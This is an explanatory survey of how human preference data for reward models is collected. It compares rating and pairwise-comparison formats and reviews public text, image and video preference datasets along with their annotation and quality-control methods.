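| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Preferences, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences, Bradley–Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Preferences, Bradley–Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then the ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |
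| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss on a pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With this weighting, preferences did about as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if training uses everything the annotators recorded.

The last two rows suggest that the comparisons contained something the ratings lacked, but the evidence is weak. After the team removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the test, the best score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

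The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same person gave both judgments in one sitting, with both responses in view. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 3 is unlikely to prefer the 3. The team also averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart. A slight preference between two equally rated responses barely affects a correlation, but it counts as a full mismatch in the 2023 study. The 2024 result shows that people can express the same judgment in either format, but not that people who only rate would reach the same verdicts as people who only compare.

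### Is it the choosing or the seeing?

In a comparison, the annotator sees a second response and also has to weigh the two against each other. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and only saying which of two was better.

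| Krippendorff's alpha | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest when the translators saw both versions side by side and marked errors. Choosing a winner without marking errors raised agreement only slightly. This is likely because a translator working on one text at a time may flag a mistake in one version and miss the same mistake in the other. In Chinese-to-English translation, translators marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw the versions one at a time and 68% when they saw them side by side.

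This experiment also shows that ratings can produce fewer ties than comparisons. Scores based on marked errors are so fine-grained that only about 7% of pairs tied, against 16% to 19% when the translators compared translations directly. Equal ratings are much more common on a 1–7 scale.

Even when the same translators did the judging, individual verdicts depended on the format. One-at-a-time marking and simple choice agreed on about 55% of pairs, and the two side-by-side formats agreed on about 63%. But all three formats ranked nine of the ten pairs of translation systems in the same order, and the tenth difference was not statistically significant under simple choice. The format therefore matters less for comparing systems than for training on individual labels. One weakness of the comparison is that the one-at-a-time judgments date from 2023 and the others from 2024.

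### Images, video and speech

The closest match to this experiment for images is a study of Chinese paintings, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts judged 150 paintings on five qualities, first by rating them from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, by comparing pairs, with ties allowed. The same five experts judged each painting in both formats. All five agreed on 42.4% of the comparisons, and on 28.7% of the same pairs when the team derived the verdicts from the ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does, was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for ratings.

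The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they had reference paintings for each score. One expert gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem, but the experts made them after the ratings, when they all already knew the paintings, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7, because the team used 612 pairs to get a full ranking of 50 paintings in each category. A typical preference dataset has only two responses to a prompt, so one comparison replaces two ratings. The two methods would then take similar amounts of time, since the median expert time was 21 to 28 seconds for a pair and 12 to 46 seconds for a single painting.

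Liu and colleagues found that training on comparisons worked better for video. Their result is stronger evidence than most because the same annotators gave both kinds of label. But the team measured accuracy on held-out comparisons, and in the 2023 study, training on comparisons looked better when the test also used comparisons.

The evidence for speech is indirect. Fan and Williamson (2026), in *PrefSQA*, argue that preferences derived from mean opinion scores carry extra noise, because listeners gave those scores in a different kind of test. They trained several models to predict which of two recordings sounds better. The best accuracy was 73% on one set of pairs derived from ratings, and 87% and 70% on two sets of direct comparisons. The recordings differ from set to set, so it is unclear whether the differences in accuracy come from noise in the format or from how hard the pairs are to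 judge.

### Comparisons magnify small differences

In experiments, AI judges, which are models that evaluate responses, were swayed more by style when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response that a judge had liked less to make it sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when comparing, but only 9% of the time when scoring separately. In another test, both responses followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of these pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

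The way of asking also affects judgments of sound. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), adding a second of silence to each end of a clip hardly changed the score one speech judge gave it, but when the same judge compared the two versions, it almost always chose the one without the silence. Other judges reacted less consistently.

Separate scores are steadier partly because they are less sensitive to any difference between responses, including real ones. *PersEvalBench* (2026) uses 403 pairs in which only one response makes appropriate use of what is known about the user. Scoring each response from 1 to 5 put the appropriate one ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and was wrong in about 1%. Comparing the two responses directly was right in 89.0% of pairs and wrong in most of the rest. Breaking the ties at random would bring scoring's accuracy to about 81%, still below that of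 direct comparison.

Comparing responses also introduces a bias toward one position. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), AI judges disagree with each other far less when they choose between two responses than when they score a response from 0 to 5. But showing the responses in only one order can shift a win rate by more than 7 points, the typical improvement that papers report. Averaging over both orders corrects for this. None of these experiments tested whether people are as easily distracted as AI judges.

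### Which format to use

Comparisons with a strength label are the best default for training a reward model to tell similar responses apart. The human studies of translation, paintings and video all favor comparison, though the gains in agreement are mostly modest, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* found ratings just as useful for training. If annotators have time, it makes sense to have them rate both responses side by side and then choose one, because the two labels complement each other.

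Ratings work better when a developer needs a cutoff, for example to keep only good responses for further training. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends reward models that score one image at a time for this purpose, including those trained on comparisons, but scores from comparison-trained models must be calibrated first. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so zero has no particular meaning in any model trained with it. The best reward model of Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse. A model trained on ratings instead predicts numbers that the annotators' instructions define.

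A reward model can learn from labels in one format and give its judgments in another. Scoring 16 responses separately takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026) therefore trains its image reward model partly on comparisons but has it score images one at a time when tuning a generator.

There is less evidence on whether to allow ties. Wang and colleagues left them out so that annotators would look harder for differences, while *SoliReward* (2025) argues that forcing a choice between similar videos adds noise. Neither team collected the same judgments with and without a tie option. The painting experts declared ties in between 0% and 26% of their judgments, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A forced choice is safer with several annotators per pair, since a close pair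 will show up as a split vote. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 22% of pairs averaged out to a tie although no annotator could declare one. With a single annotator, a forced choice doesn't show that a pair was close, so a tie option is worth having.

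## What preference data are collected for models that answer in text?

Public preference datasets for text differ most in who judges the responses. Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to build HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless"). Wang and colleagues at Nvidia hired specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) relied on volunteers. The website Arena, formerly LMArena, lets anyone send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better response, and LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 of these votes. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people about their backgrounds and values, then recorded their conversations with models.

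| | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer3-Preference | OpenAssistant | Arena 140K | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators** | US crowdworkers | Specialists hired through two vendors | Volunteers | Visitors to a website | Paid survey participants |
| **Prompts** | Written by the annotators | From logs of real chatbot use | Written by volunteers | Written by the visitors | Written by the participants |
| **Responses** | Mostly versions of one Anthropic model | 17 models, two per prompt | Almost all written by volunteers | 53 models, two per vote | 21 models, up to four per opening prompt |
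| **Question** | Which is more helpful (or more harmful)? | Which is better, and by how much? | In what order would you rank these? | Which is better, or is it a tie, or are both bad? | How good is this, from "terrible" to "perfect"? |
| **Size** | About 162,000 comparisons | 40,476 comparisons | 69,614 replies, not all ranked | About 140,000 votes | 68,371 rated responses in 8,011 conversations |
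| **Quality control** | Spot-checks of the annotators' writing | Entry requirements, 3–5 annotators per pair, filtering | Spam labels, points, moderators | Model names hidden until the vote | Recruitment quotas, short responses |
| **License** | MIT | CC BY 4.0 | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 for participants' text, noncommercial for model responses |

### Writing the question or knowing the answer

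In HH-RLHF, Arena and PRISM, the person who judges a response also wrote the prompt. They know what they wanted but may not know whether the response is true. For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Wang and colleagues took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and matched them to people qualified to judge the responses. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and engineering prompts, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web but not use a language model. They were also instructed to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so a reward model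 can learn little from the dataset about some of the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

Expert annotators' judgments depend on their instructions. For code, Wang and colleagues asked whether a response worked, had enough comments and followed a recognized style. A reward model trained only on these 8,857 comparisons picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%. A reward model trained on the science and engineering comparisons, which exclude coding tasks, scored 66.7%. The code data would probably work better alongside tests that run the programs.

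The choice of vendor may also affect the ratings. Annotators hired through Scale AI, who judged everything in English, mostly called one response "better" than the other. The multilingual annotators, hired through the company Translated, most often gave a final rating close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Either way, "better" may not mean the same thing in both parts of the dataset.

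A reward model trained on both halves of the data scored lower on both of the team's tests than one trained on only the English half or only the multilingual half. Tuning with a reward model trained on the English half raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts.

### Checking the judgments

Bai and colleagues checked their annotators' writing instead of their choices. Early on, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the team kept those who held the most sophisticated and varied conversations, reasoning that people who write well also judge well. The team later measured only 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, which is poor support for that reasoning.

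HelpSteer3-Preference has much stricter checks. The team dropped a pair if even one annotator marked both responses as invalid, or if the three ratings closest to one another still differed by more than two steps. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, at 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones (1 is perfect). But the team calculated this after removing outlying ratings and the most contested pairs, so it isn't comparable with the 63% for HH-RLHF.

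OpenAssistant had no budget for paid quality checks, so it used methods from online communities. Volunteers labeled each other's messages for spam and quality, earned points when others ranked their replies highly, and competed on leaderboards. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users who drew the most complaints. Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the team merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that accepts pairwise results from the widest margin to the narrowest and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

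OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, contains 161,443 messages in 66,497 conversation trees. A tree is a prompt with several replies, each of which can lead to further messages. Writing opening prompts was the most popular task, and 52,159 of the trees are a single prompt with no replies. Only 10,968 trees are complete, and they contain 92,365 messages. These messages come disproportionately from a small number of heavy contributors, and although the dataset includes 35 languages, English and Spanish dominate.

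Kirk and colleagues kept unusual judgments because they wanted to record how people disagree about values. Instead of defining a good response for participants, they controlled who took part. The UK and US samples roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies recruited the rest from across world regions. However, all participants spoke English, and the sample still leans toward white, Western and educated people.

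The PRISM researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Participants rated responses with a slider that hid the score, so that they would not anchor on earlier scores. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, because people might otherwise reward length. Differences in style remained, because the responses to an opening prompt come from different models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM learn to favor the writing style of particular models.

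Arena has the least control over its annotators and compensates by collecting many votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024) reported good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of experts, though the models it tested are now obsolete. The 2025 release has prompts in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half of the prompts in English. Unlike PRISM, it includes no information about who the voters are.

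Arena's voters can also choose "both bad" instead of a tie, but converting the votes can easily erase this distinction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the dataset for evaluation research, scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or "both bad" as 0.

### From single answers to whole conversations

Early datasets, such as the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, cover tasks that need only one response to an input. HH-RLHF covers conversations, with about four comparisons in each. After each comparison, the conversation continues from the response the crowdworker picked.

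For the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful response to continue from, so the conversations tended to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to continue from the better response instead.

From the second turn on, PRISM participants continue with the model they rated highest and compare two responses from it. These responses are more alike than responses from different models, and their ratings are closer together. Preference pairs made from PRISM therefore include comparisons both between models and within one model.

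Since May 2025, Arena has done nearly the reverse. After each vote, the site brings in two new models and gives both the winning response as part of the conversation history. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes. Google's Gemini models did worse in later votes, and the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. LMArena suggests that these models do better when they continue their own family's work. A vote late in a session therefore partly reflects how well a model continues from another model's response. This is a real skill, but probably not what most users of the data think they are measuring.

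### Long answers from forum votes

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preference pairs, all taken from existing judgments, for questions that need several sentences of explanation. Nearly all the pairs come from one source, votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, because the other two sources, an early Arena release and a set of expert and nonexpert comparisons, have only about 53,000 records between them.

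Preferences in the forum dataset are inferred from votes. An early comment has more time to collect votes, so it may score higher only because it was posted first. A comment therefore counts as preferred over another only if it was written later and has the higher score. This removes the advantage of being early, but voters may never have compared the two comments, or may have rewarded a joke.

The team also had to identify questions that need long answers. It wrote a definition that excludes requests for personal advice and questions that a single fact would answer, and had a language model apply it to about 900,000 prompts. On 100 prompts that people had labeled, 92% of those the model accepted were suitable, but it accepted only 59% of the suitable ones. The dataset is therefore fairly clean but leaves out many suitable questions.

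Jahan and colleagues then scored a sample of the responses on nine qualities and fitted a simple formula to the scores. The formula predicted the preferred response 68% of the time, mainly from how coherent and complete each response was. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted it 69% of the time. Stronger models might do better, but noise in the forum votes would limit their accuracy too.

### How a model should behave

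Some prompts have no correct answer, so the annotator judges how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of this kind, whose public data are called CA-1. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects such as politics, sexual content and fairness. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. Three responses represented different realistic opinions on how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. These differences in opinion make the rankings more informative about values than if one response had simply been better written.

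OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, had the model rank the same responses that people had ranked, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure calls for some caution because it depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Spec, and OpenAI had already trained that model on human preferences.

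A ranking does not show which value led someone to prefer a response. In the same study, participants also rated possible criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. Many of them conflict. For example, on a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is to give arguments on both sides and another is to take a clear position.

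The researchers tested the criteria by having 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the response that fitted the criteria better in a little over 60% of comparisons, while the crowd's average ranking favored it in about 75%. The criteria therefore describe the average participant better than any single one. OpenAI also published a shorter version with about four compatible criteria per prompt, which is easier to use but, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge, tends to keep the majority's views.

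### Working websites

The largest outputs people now compare are finished pieces of software. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built Arena Webdev Preferences from votes in July 2026. Each Arena user asked for a website, game or data application, tried the versions built by two unnamed AI agents, and then voted. Each record contains the prompt, both finished sites and a full log of each agent's actions. The average site has 1,940 lines of code in about 16 files.

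The researchers kept 6,858 comparisons and released 6,390. They dropped every tie, every pair in which a site failed to build, and pairs whose code differed by less than 5%. They also required users to spend between one and ten minutes before voting (the median was just over three). These filters remove careless clicks, but they must also remove some easy cases, since it takes only a few seconds to see that a page is blank. The researchers also excluded users in the European Union, the UK and several neighboring countries.

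Users judge a site by using it, so a reward model given only the code lacks some of the information they had. Chi and colleagues had an AI agent click through each site and recorded its screen. A reward model given only the code predicted 68.2% of the votes, and one given both the code and the recordings predicted 70.2%. Tuning a model with a reward model given only the recordings also led to a build failure rate 7.2 percentage points lower than tuning with a code-only reward model.

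### Answers about pictures

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its best-known fault is describing things that are not in the picture. For example, it may mention a kettle when the picture shows a kitchen without one, because kitchens usually have kettles. Annotators can catch this error without expertise if they look at the picture carefully.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-RLHF, the first project to apply the full human-feedback method to these models. Annotators compared two responses about an image and marked the one with more invented details. The team collected 10,000 such pairs for about $3,000 and trained a reward model on them. Because a reward model can misjudge an image and reward invented details, the researchers also gave it extra facts during tuning, such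 as a human-written caption. Their model scored 60% higher than earlier ones on MMHal-Bench, a test they created to measure invented details.

An ordinary preference pair does not show which details a response invented, so Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct the faulty segments instead. The team then changed how DPO calculates the log probability of a response, giving words in the corrected segments extra weight:

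$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log p_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big]$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the model's probability for word *i*, given the image, the prompt and the words before it. The weight γ is greater than 1, and *N* is the number of unchanged words plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If an annotator changes 3 words out of 60 and γ is 5, those 3 words carry 21% of the total weight instead of 5%.

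RLHF-V reduced its model's rate of invented content by 34.8% with only about 1,400 corrected responses, and did better than LLaVA-RLHF, which used 10,000 pairs. This is good evidence that corrections are an efficient way to reduce invented content, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format because the two teams started from different models. Corrections also have a narrower use, since they can remove an invented object but are less suited to improving a response that is accurate but unhelpful.

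*MM-RLHF* (2025) covers a wider range of prompts. Its 120,000 comparison pairs include questions about videos and prompts meant to test safety. Annotators scored the responses for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked them, and wrote down their reasons. The researchers used these reasons to train a reward model that writes a critique before giving a score. In tuning, they gave more weight to pairs whose responses this reward model scored far apart. They report that LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model from 2024, improved by 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety.

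These datasets mostly use prompts that researchers selected. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) instead released 30,000 votes by Arena users who uploaded their own images, and found that style had a strong influence on open-ended tasks such as captioning. Arena still runs a separate arena for questions about images, one of ten that now range from text to video editing. Much other recent work on vision-language models uses AI labels instead of human ones.

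### What companies keep private

Only a small part of the preference data that developers buy is public. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, and Meta released none of that data. Meta reported more than a million comparisons, so each would have cost several dollars. By contrast, PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for sessions that averaged 70 minutes, or about £15,750 for all 1,500 participants and 23 pence per rated response. Part of the gap is what vendors charge to recruit and train annotators and check their work.

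Nathan Lambert, who bought preference data while working at the AI company Hugging Face, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one human judgment costs a dollar or more, and sometimes more than ten. He says good vendors have more customers than they can serve, and a buyer may have to book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead. The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches.

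Hugging Face's contract ran for six weeks. The team used the first batches to calibrate the annotators and hoped its model would improve by the fourth or fifth. It didn't, because the team was not yet ready to use the data well. Under the contract, the annotators still kept comparing responses from models in which the team had little confidence. Lambert thinks companies probably waste millions of dollars on data that never reach a final model.

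Contracts also help explain why so little of this material becomes public. According to Lambert, many forbid the buyer by default to release what it makes with the data. Nvidia could publish HelpSteer3-Preference partly because it avoided such restrictions from the start. It chose models whose licenses allow commercial use, made a separate agreement with Mistral for two others, and replaced ChatGPT's replies in the older conversations with text from its own selection of models. Arena also keeps private the 20,160 comparisons that trained the website reward model.

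Companies rarely publish their instructions to annotators either. OpenAI released those for InstructGPT in 2022, and Nvidia published its own in full, including the rule that a response in the wrong language must lose points. For most commercial models, outsiders have at best a public statement of intended behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Lambert points out that outsiders cannot see how a company turns that statement into instructions, so they cannot check whether a model's behavior matches what its annotators were told to prefer.

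## What preference data are collected for image and video generation?

Annotators consider whether a generated image matches the prompt, looks good and has no visible faults. Some image datasets contain a separate judgment on each of these qualities, while others contain only the annotator's overall choice. Video datasets add judgments of motion and, more recently, sound.

### What annotators weigh in a picture

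In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators detailed definitions of a good picture. Alignment means how well the picture matches the prompt, so a picture without a cat scores low for the prompt "a cat dressed as Napoleon Bonaparte". Fidelity covers both visible faults and beauty, so a Spider-Man with more than two legs scores low. Annotators also judged harmlessness, such as whether a picture was violent or disturbing. The most common problem by far was distorted, missing or extra body parts, which affected about 21% of images on average across prompt types. The images came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator.

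*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He et al., 2023) treats plausibility (the absence of visible faults) and aesthetics as separate qualities. The distinction is useful because a beautiful portrait can still show a person with six fingers on one hand.

A single overall choice combines several criteria, such as how good an image looks and how well it matches the prompt. Suppose one picture contains everything in the prompt but looks dull, and another is striking but leaves out an object. An annotator who picks the second may care more about looks or may have missed the omission, but the label is the same in both cases.

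Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between pairs of AI-generated images. They also recorded how long each choice took and how confident the person was. Ordinary preference pairs include none of these measurements. The participants received no criteria, and the researchers had left out pairs with severe faults. A choice took 11 seconds on average. People looked at the picture they chose only slightly longer than at the other (2.30 against 2.13 seconds), and they reported high confidence in fewer than half of their choices. When they were unsure, they looked back and forth between the pictures more often.

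A reward model trained on overall choices can almost entirely miss a quality such as plausibility. Liang and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from PickScore, a reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic. The correlation was 0.35 for alignment, 0.13 for aesthetics and 0.01 for plausibility. The test is somewhat harsh, because PickScore learned only to compare pictures made from the same prompt. But when Liang and colleagues trained CLIP, the kind of model PickScore is built on, directly on plausibility ratings, the correlation reached 0.39. This suggests that the choices in Pick-a-Pic contained little information about faults, probably because only about 10% of its images are free of them. Both pictures in a pair therefore usually had faults, and users chose on other grounds.

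### Four datasets from 2023

| | Pick-a-Pic | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators** | Users of a web application | Trained staff of an annotation company | 50 hired annotators and 7 checkers | Three annotators per image |
| **Prompts** | Written by the users | Taken from DiffusionDB, a public collection of user prompts and images | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | Taken from Pick-a-Pic |
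| **Task** | Pick one of two pictures or declare a tie | Rate each picture, tick its faults, then rank all of them | Rank the pictures | Mark faulty areas and misrepresented words, then give four ratings |
| **Size** | 583,747 training pairs in the first version | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | 798,090 choices | About 18,000 images |

Pick-a-Pic's users choose between images generated from their own prompts. After each choice, the application replaces the rejected image with a new one, so a good image can appear in many pairs. Kirstain and colleagues tried three designs: four images without ties, two without ties, and two with ties. They chose the last because it produced the most engagement and the highest agreement between people.

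The team had little control over who took part. Users had to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned users who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the application at once. Still, *Human Preference Score v2* reports that 34.9% of the pairs come from the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues gave pairs from frequent prompts less weight when they trained PickScore. PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, slightly better than human outsiders had done.

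ImageRewardDB records much more about each picture. Annotators rate its overall quality, alignment with the prompt and fidelity from 1 to 7, and tick boxes for problems such as blur or distorted bodies. They then rank the four to nine pictures for each prompt by dragging them into five slots, from best to worst. Each slot holds at most two pictures, so anyone ranking nine must declare at least four ties. The software rejects rankings that contradict the ratings, which catches careless mistakes but also means the rankings cannot serve as an independent check on the ratings.

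Xu and colleagues also told annotators how to weigh different qualities. Fidelity and harmlessness usually come first, but an image that matches the prompt clearly better can rank higher if it is only slightly worse in other ways. A reward model trained on these rankings therefore learns a mix of annotators' preferences and the instructions they followed. Even with these instructions, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs.

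*Human Preference Score v2* focused more on problems with the prompts. People who use image generators often pad their requests with style words. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention the website ArtStation. Some requests also contradict themselves, such as one for the goddess Isis that asks for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. The paper used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences, which are easier to judge images against. However, the rewritten Isis prompt asks only for a regal picture of the goddess and doesn't mention oil painting, so the annotators judged something different from the user's request.

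Candidates to annotate HPD v2 ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% passed. Those whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still be hired if they gave a good explanation. The paper lists the annotators as experts in one table, but its text describes them as ordinary people with no training in art.

RichHF-18K is the only one of the four that marks where the flaws in an image are. Annotators click on each flaw, and each click covers a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. They also click on areas that don't match the prompt, then select the prompt words that are depicted wrongly or left out. If the prompt is "a yellow cat" and the cat is black, they select "yellow". Finally, they rate plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. Liang and colleagues average the clicks of three annotators into a heat map, which is brightest where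 all three saw a problem. They also average the ratings, and they use a majority vote to decide whether each word counts as mismatched.

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict these marks, then repaired images by having an image generator repaint only the areas the model flagged. They also used the model's predicted scores to choose further training data for Muse, an image generator that had made none of the pictures in RichHF-18K, and Muse's output improved.

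*RPO* (2025) replaces the marks with written criticism from a vision-language model. A second model turns the criticism into editing instructions, and the edited picture can form a preference pair with the original. The team chose this feedback after comparing it with several other sources, including the RichHF-18K marks. But the comparison used reward models to score the edited pictures, so its results are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

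### HPDv3

By 2025, image generators were much better than the ones behind these datasets. That year, *HPSv3* introduced HPDv3, which extends HPD v2 to 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. One part reuses HPD v2's prompts with images from more recent models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Another part starts from 57,759 high-quality photographs. A vision-language model describes each photograph, and image generators create new images from the description. The third part comes from Midjourney, a commercial image generator whose users see four images for each prompt and select the one they like.

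The photographs are meant to give a reward model trained on the data an upper bound on quality to measure generated pictures against. HPD v2 also included photographs, but ordinary amateur ones. The new bound is somewhat biased. The photographs are those with the top 10% of automatic aesthetic scores in each of 12 subject categories, and each prompt describes the photograph it came from, which gives that photograph an advantage in matching the prompt.

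For the first two parts, the team tested annotators before admitting them. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs, and each candidate had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, considering aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence.

*HPSv3* gives an agreement threshold of 90% in its dataset overview, but its description of the annotation gives a "confidence level exceeding 95%" for pairs used to train the reward model. If both figures are shares of the vote, then with 10 to 19 annotators the 90% threshold allows one dissenter and the 95% threshold allows none, because even 18 votes out of 19 is only 94.7%. The paper reports an average agreement of 76.5%, which is below both thresholds and so probably describes the pairs before filtering. The same figure for HPD v2 is 59.9%.

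The Midjourney part has no such check, because its labels are the choices of individual users. It contains 331,955 images. If they all come in groups of four with one winner each, they yield about 249,000 pairs, or a fifth of the dataset.

HPDv3 is also uneven in subject matter. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify 29.4% of its content as characters, 18.9% as architecture, 18.2% as art and only 9.9% as design. A poster needs correct spelling and a clear layout as well as a good picture, so Lai and colleagues built a separate set of 70,000 AI-labeled poster pairs. They judge posters on five qualities and argue that no fixed weighted average of these can reproduce an overall preference. This is plausible, since a misspelled title can ruin an otherwise beautiful poster.

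### Motion, time and sound

A video can be bad even when each frame looks fine. Movement may be jerky, or a person's face may change from one second to the next. Any sound has to fit the picture and come at the right moment.

| | VideoAlign (2025) | VAPref-10K (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | Which video has better visual quality, which has better motion, and which matches the prompt better? | Which clip is better overall, and which qualities explain the choice? |
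| **Sound** | Not judged | Judged |
| **Prompts** | 16,000 | About 9,000 |
| **Comparisons** | 182,000 | About 10,300 |
| **Typical pair** | Videos from two different models | Two clips from the same model |

To build VideoAlign, Liu and colleagues collected prompts from the internet, expanded them with a language model, and had 12 video generators produce 108,000 videos. Professional annotators compared pairs of videos on three questions and could declare a tie on any of them. Earlier video datasets contained short, low-resolution clips, and Liu and colleagues worried that reward models trained on them would penalize glitches that newer generators no longer make. About four-fifths of the videos in VideoAlign's pairs came from models released between March and September 2024, which are now old too.

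In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built VAPref-10K, a preference dataset for models that generate video and sound together. They started with real clips from YouTube, Bilibili, films and television. One AI model described each clip, and another turned the description into a prompt. Annotators then watched two generated clips, picked the better one, and selected their reasons from a list: match to the prompt, fit between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence.

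The 9,146 training comparisons are deliberately hard. Both clips in a pair come from the same model and prompt and differ only in the random noise the model started from, so a reward model cannot choose correctly by recognizing which generator is usually better. Because training only on such close pairs can make a reward model's judgments unstable, Huang and colleagues first trained theirs on 4,390 easy pairs, in which a strong generator competed with a weaker one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, labeled the easy pairs because its labels had matched people's on 80% of easy pairs in a trial. People labeled the hard pairs, where the match was only 60%.

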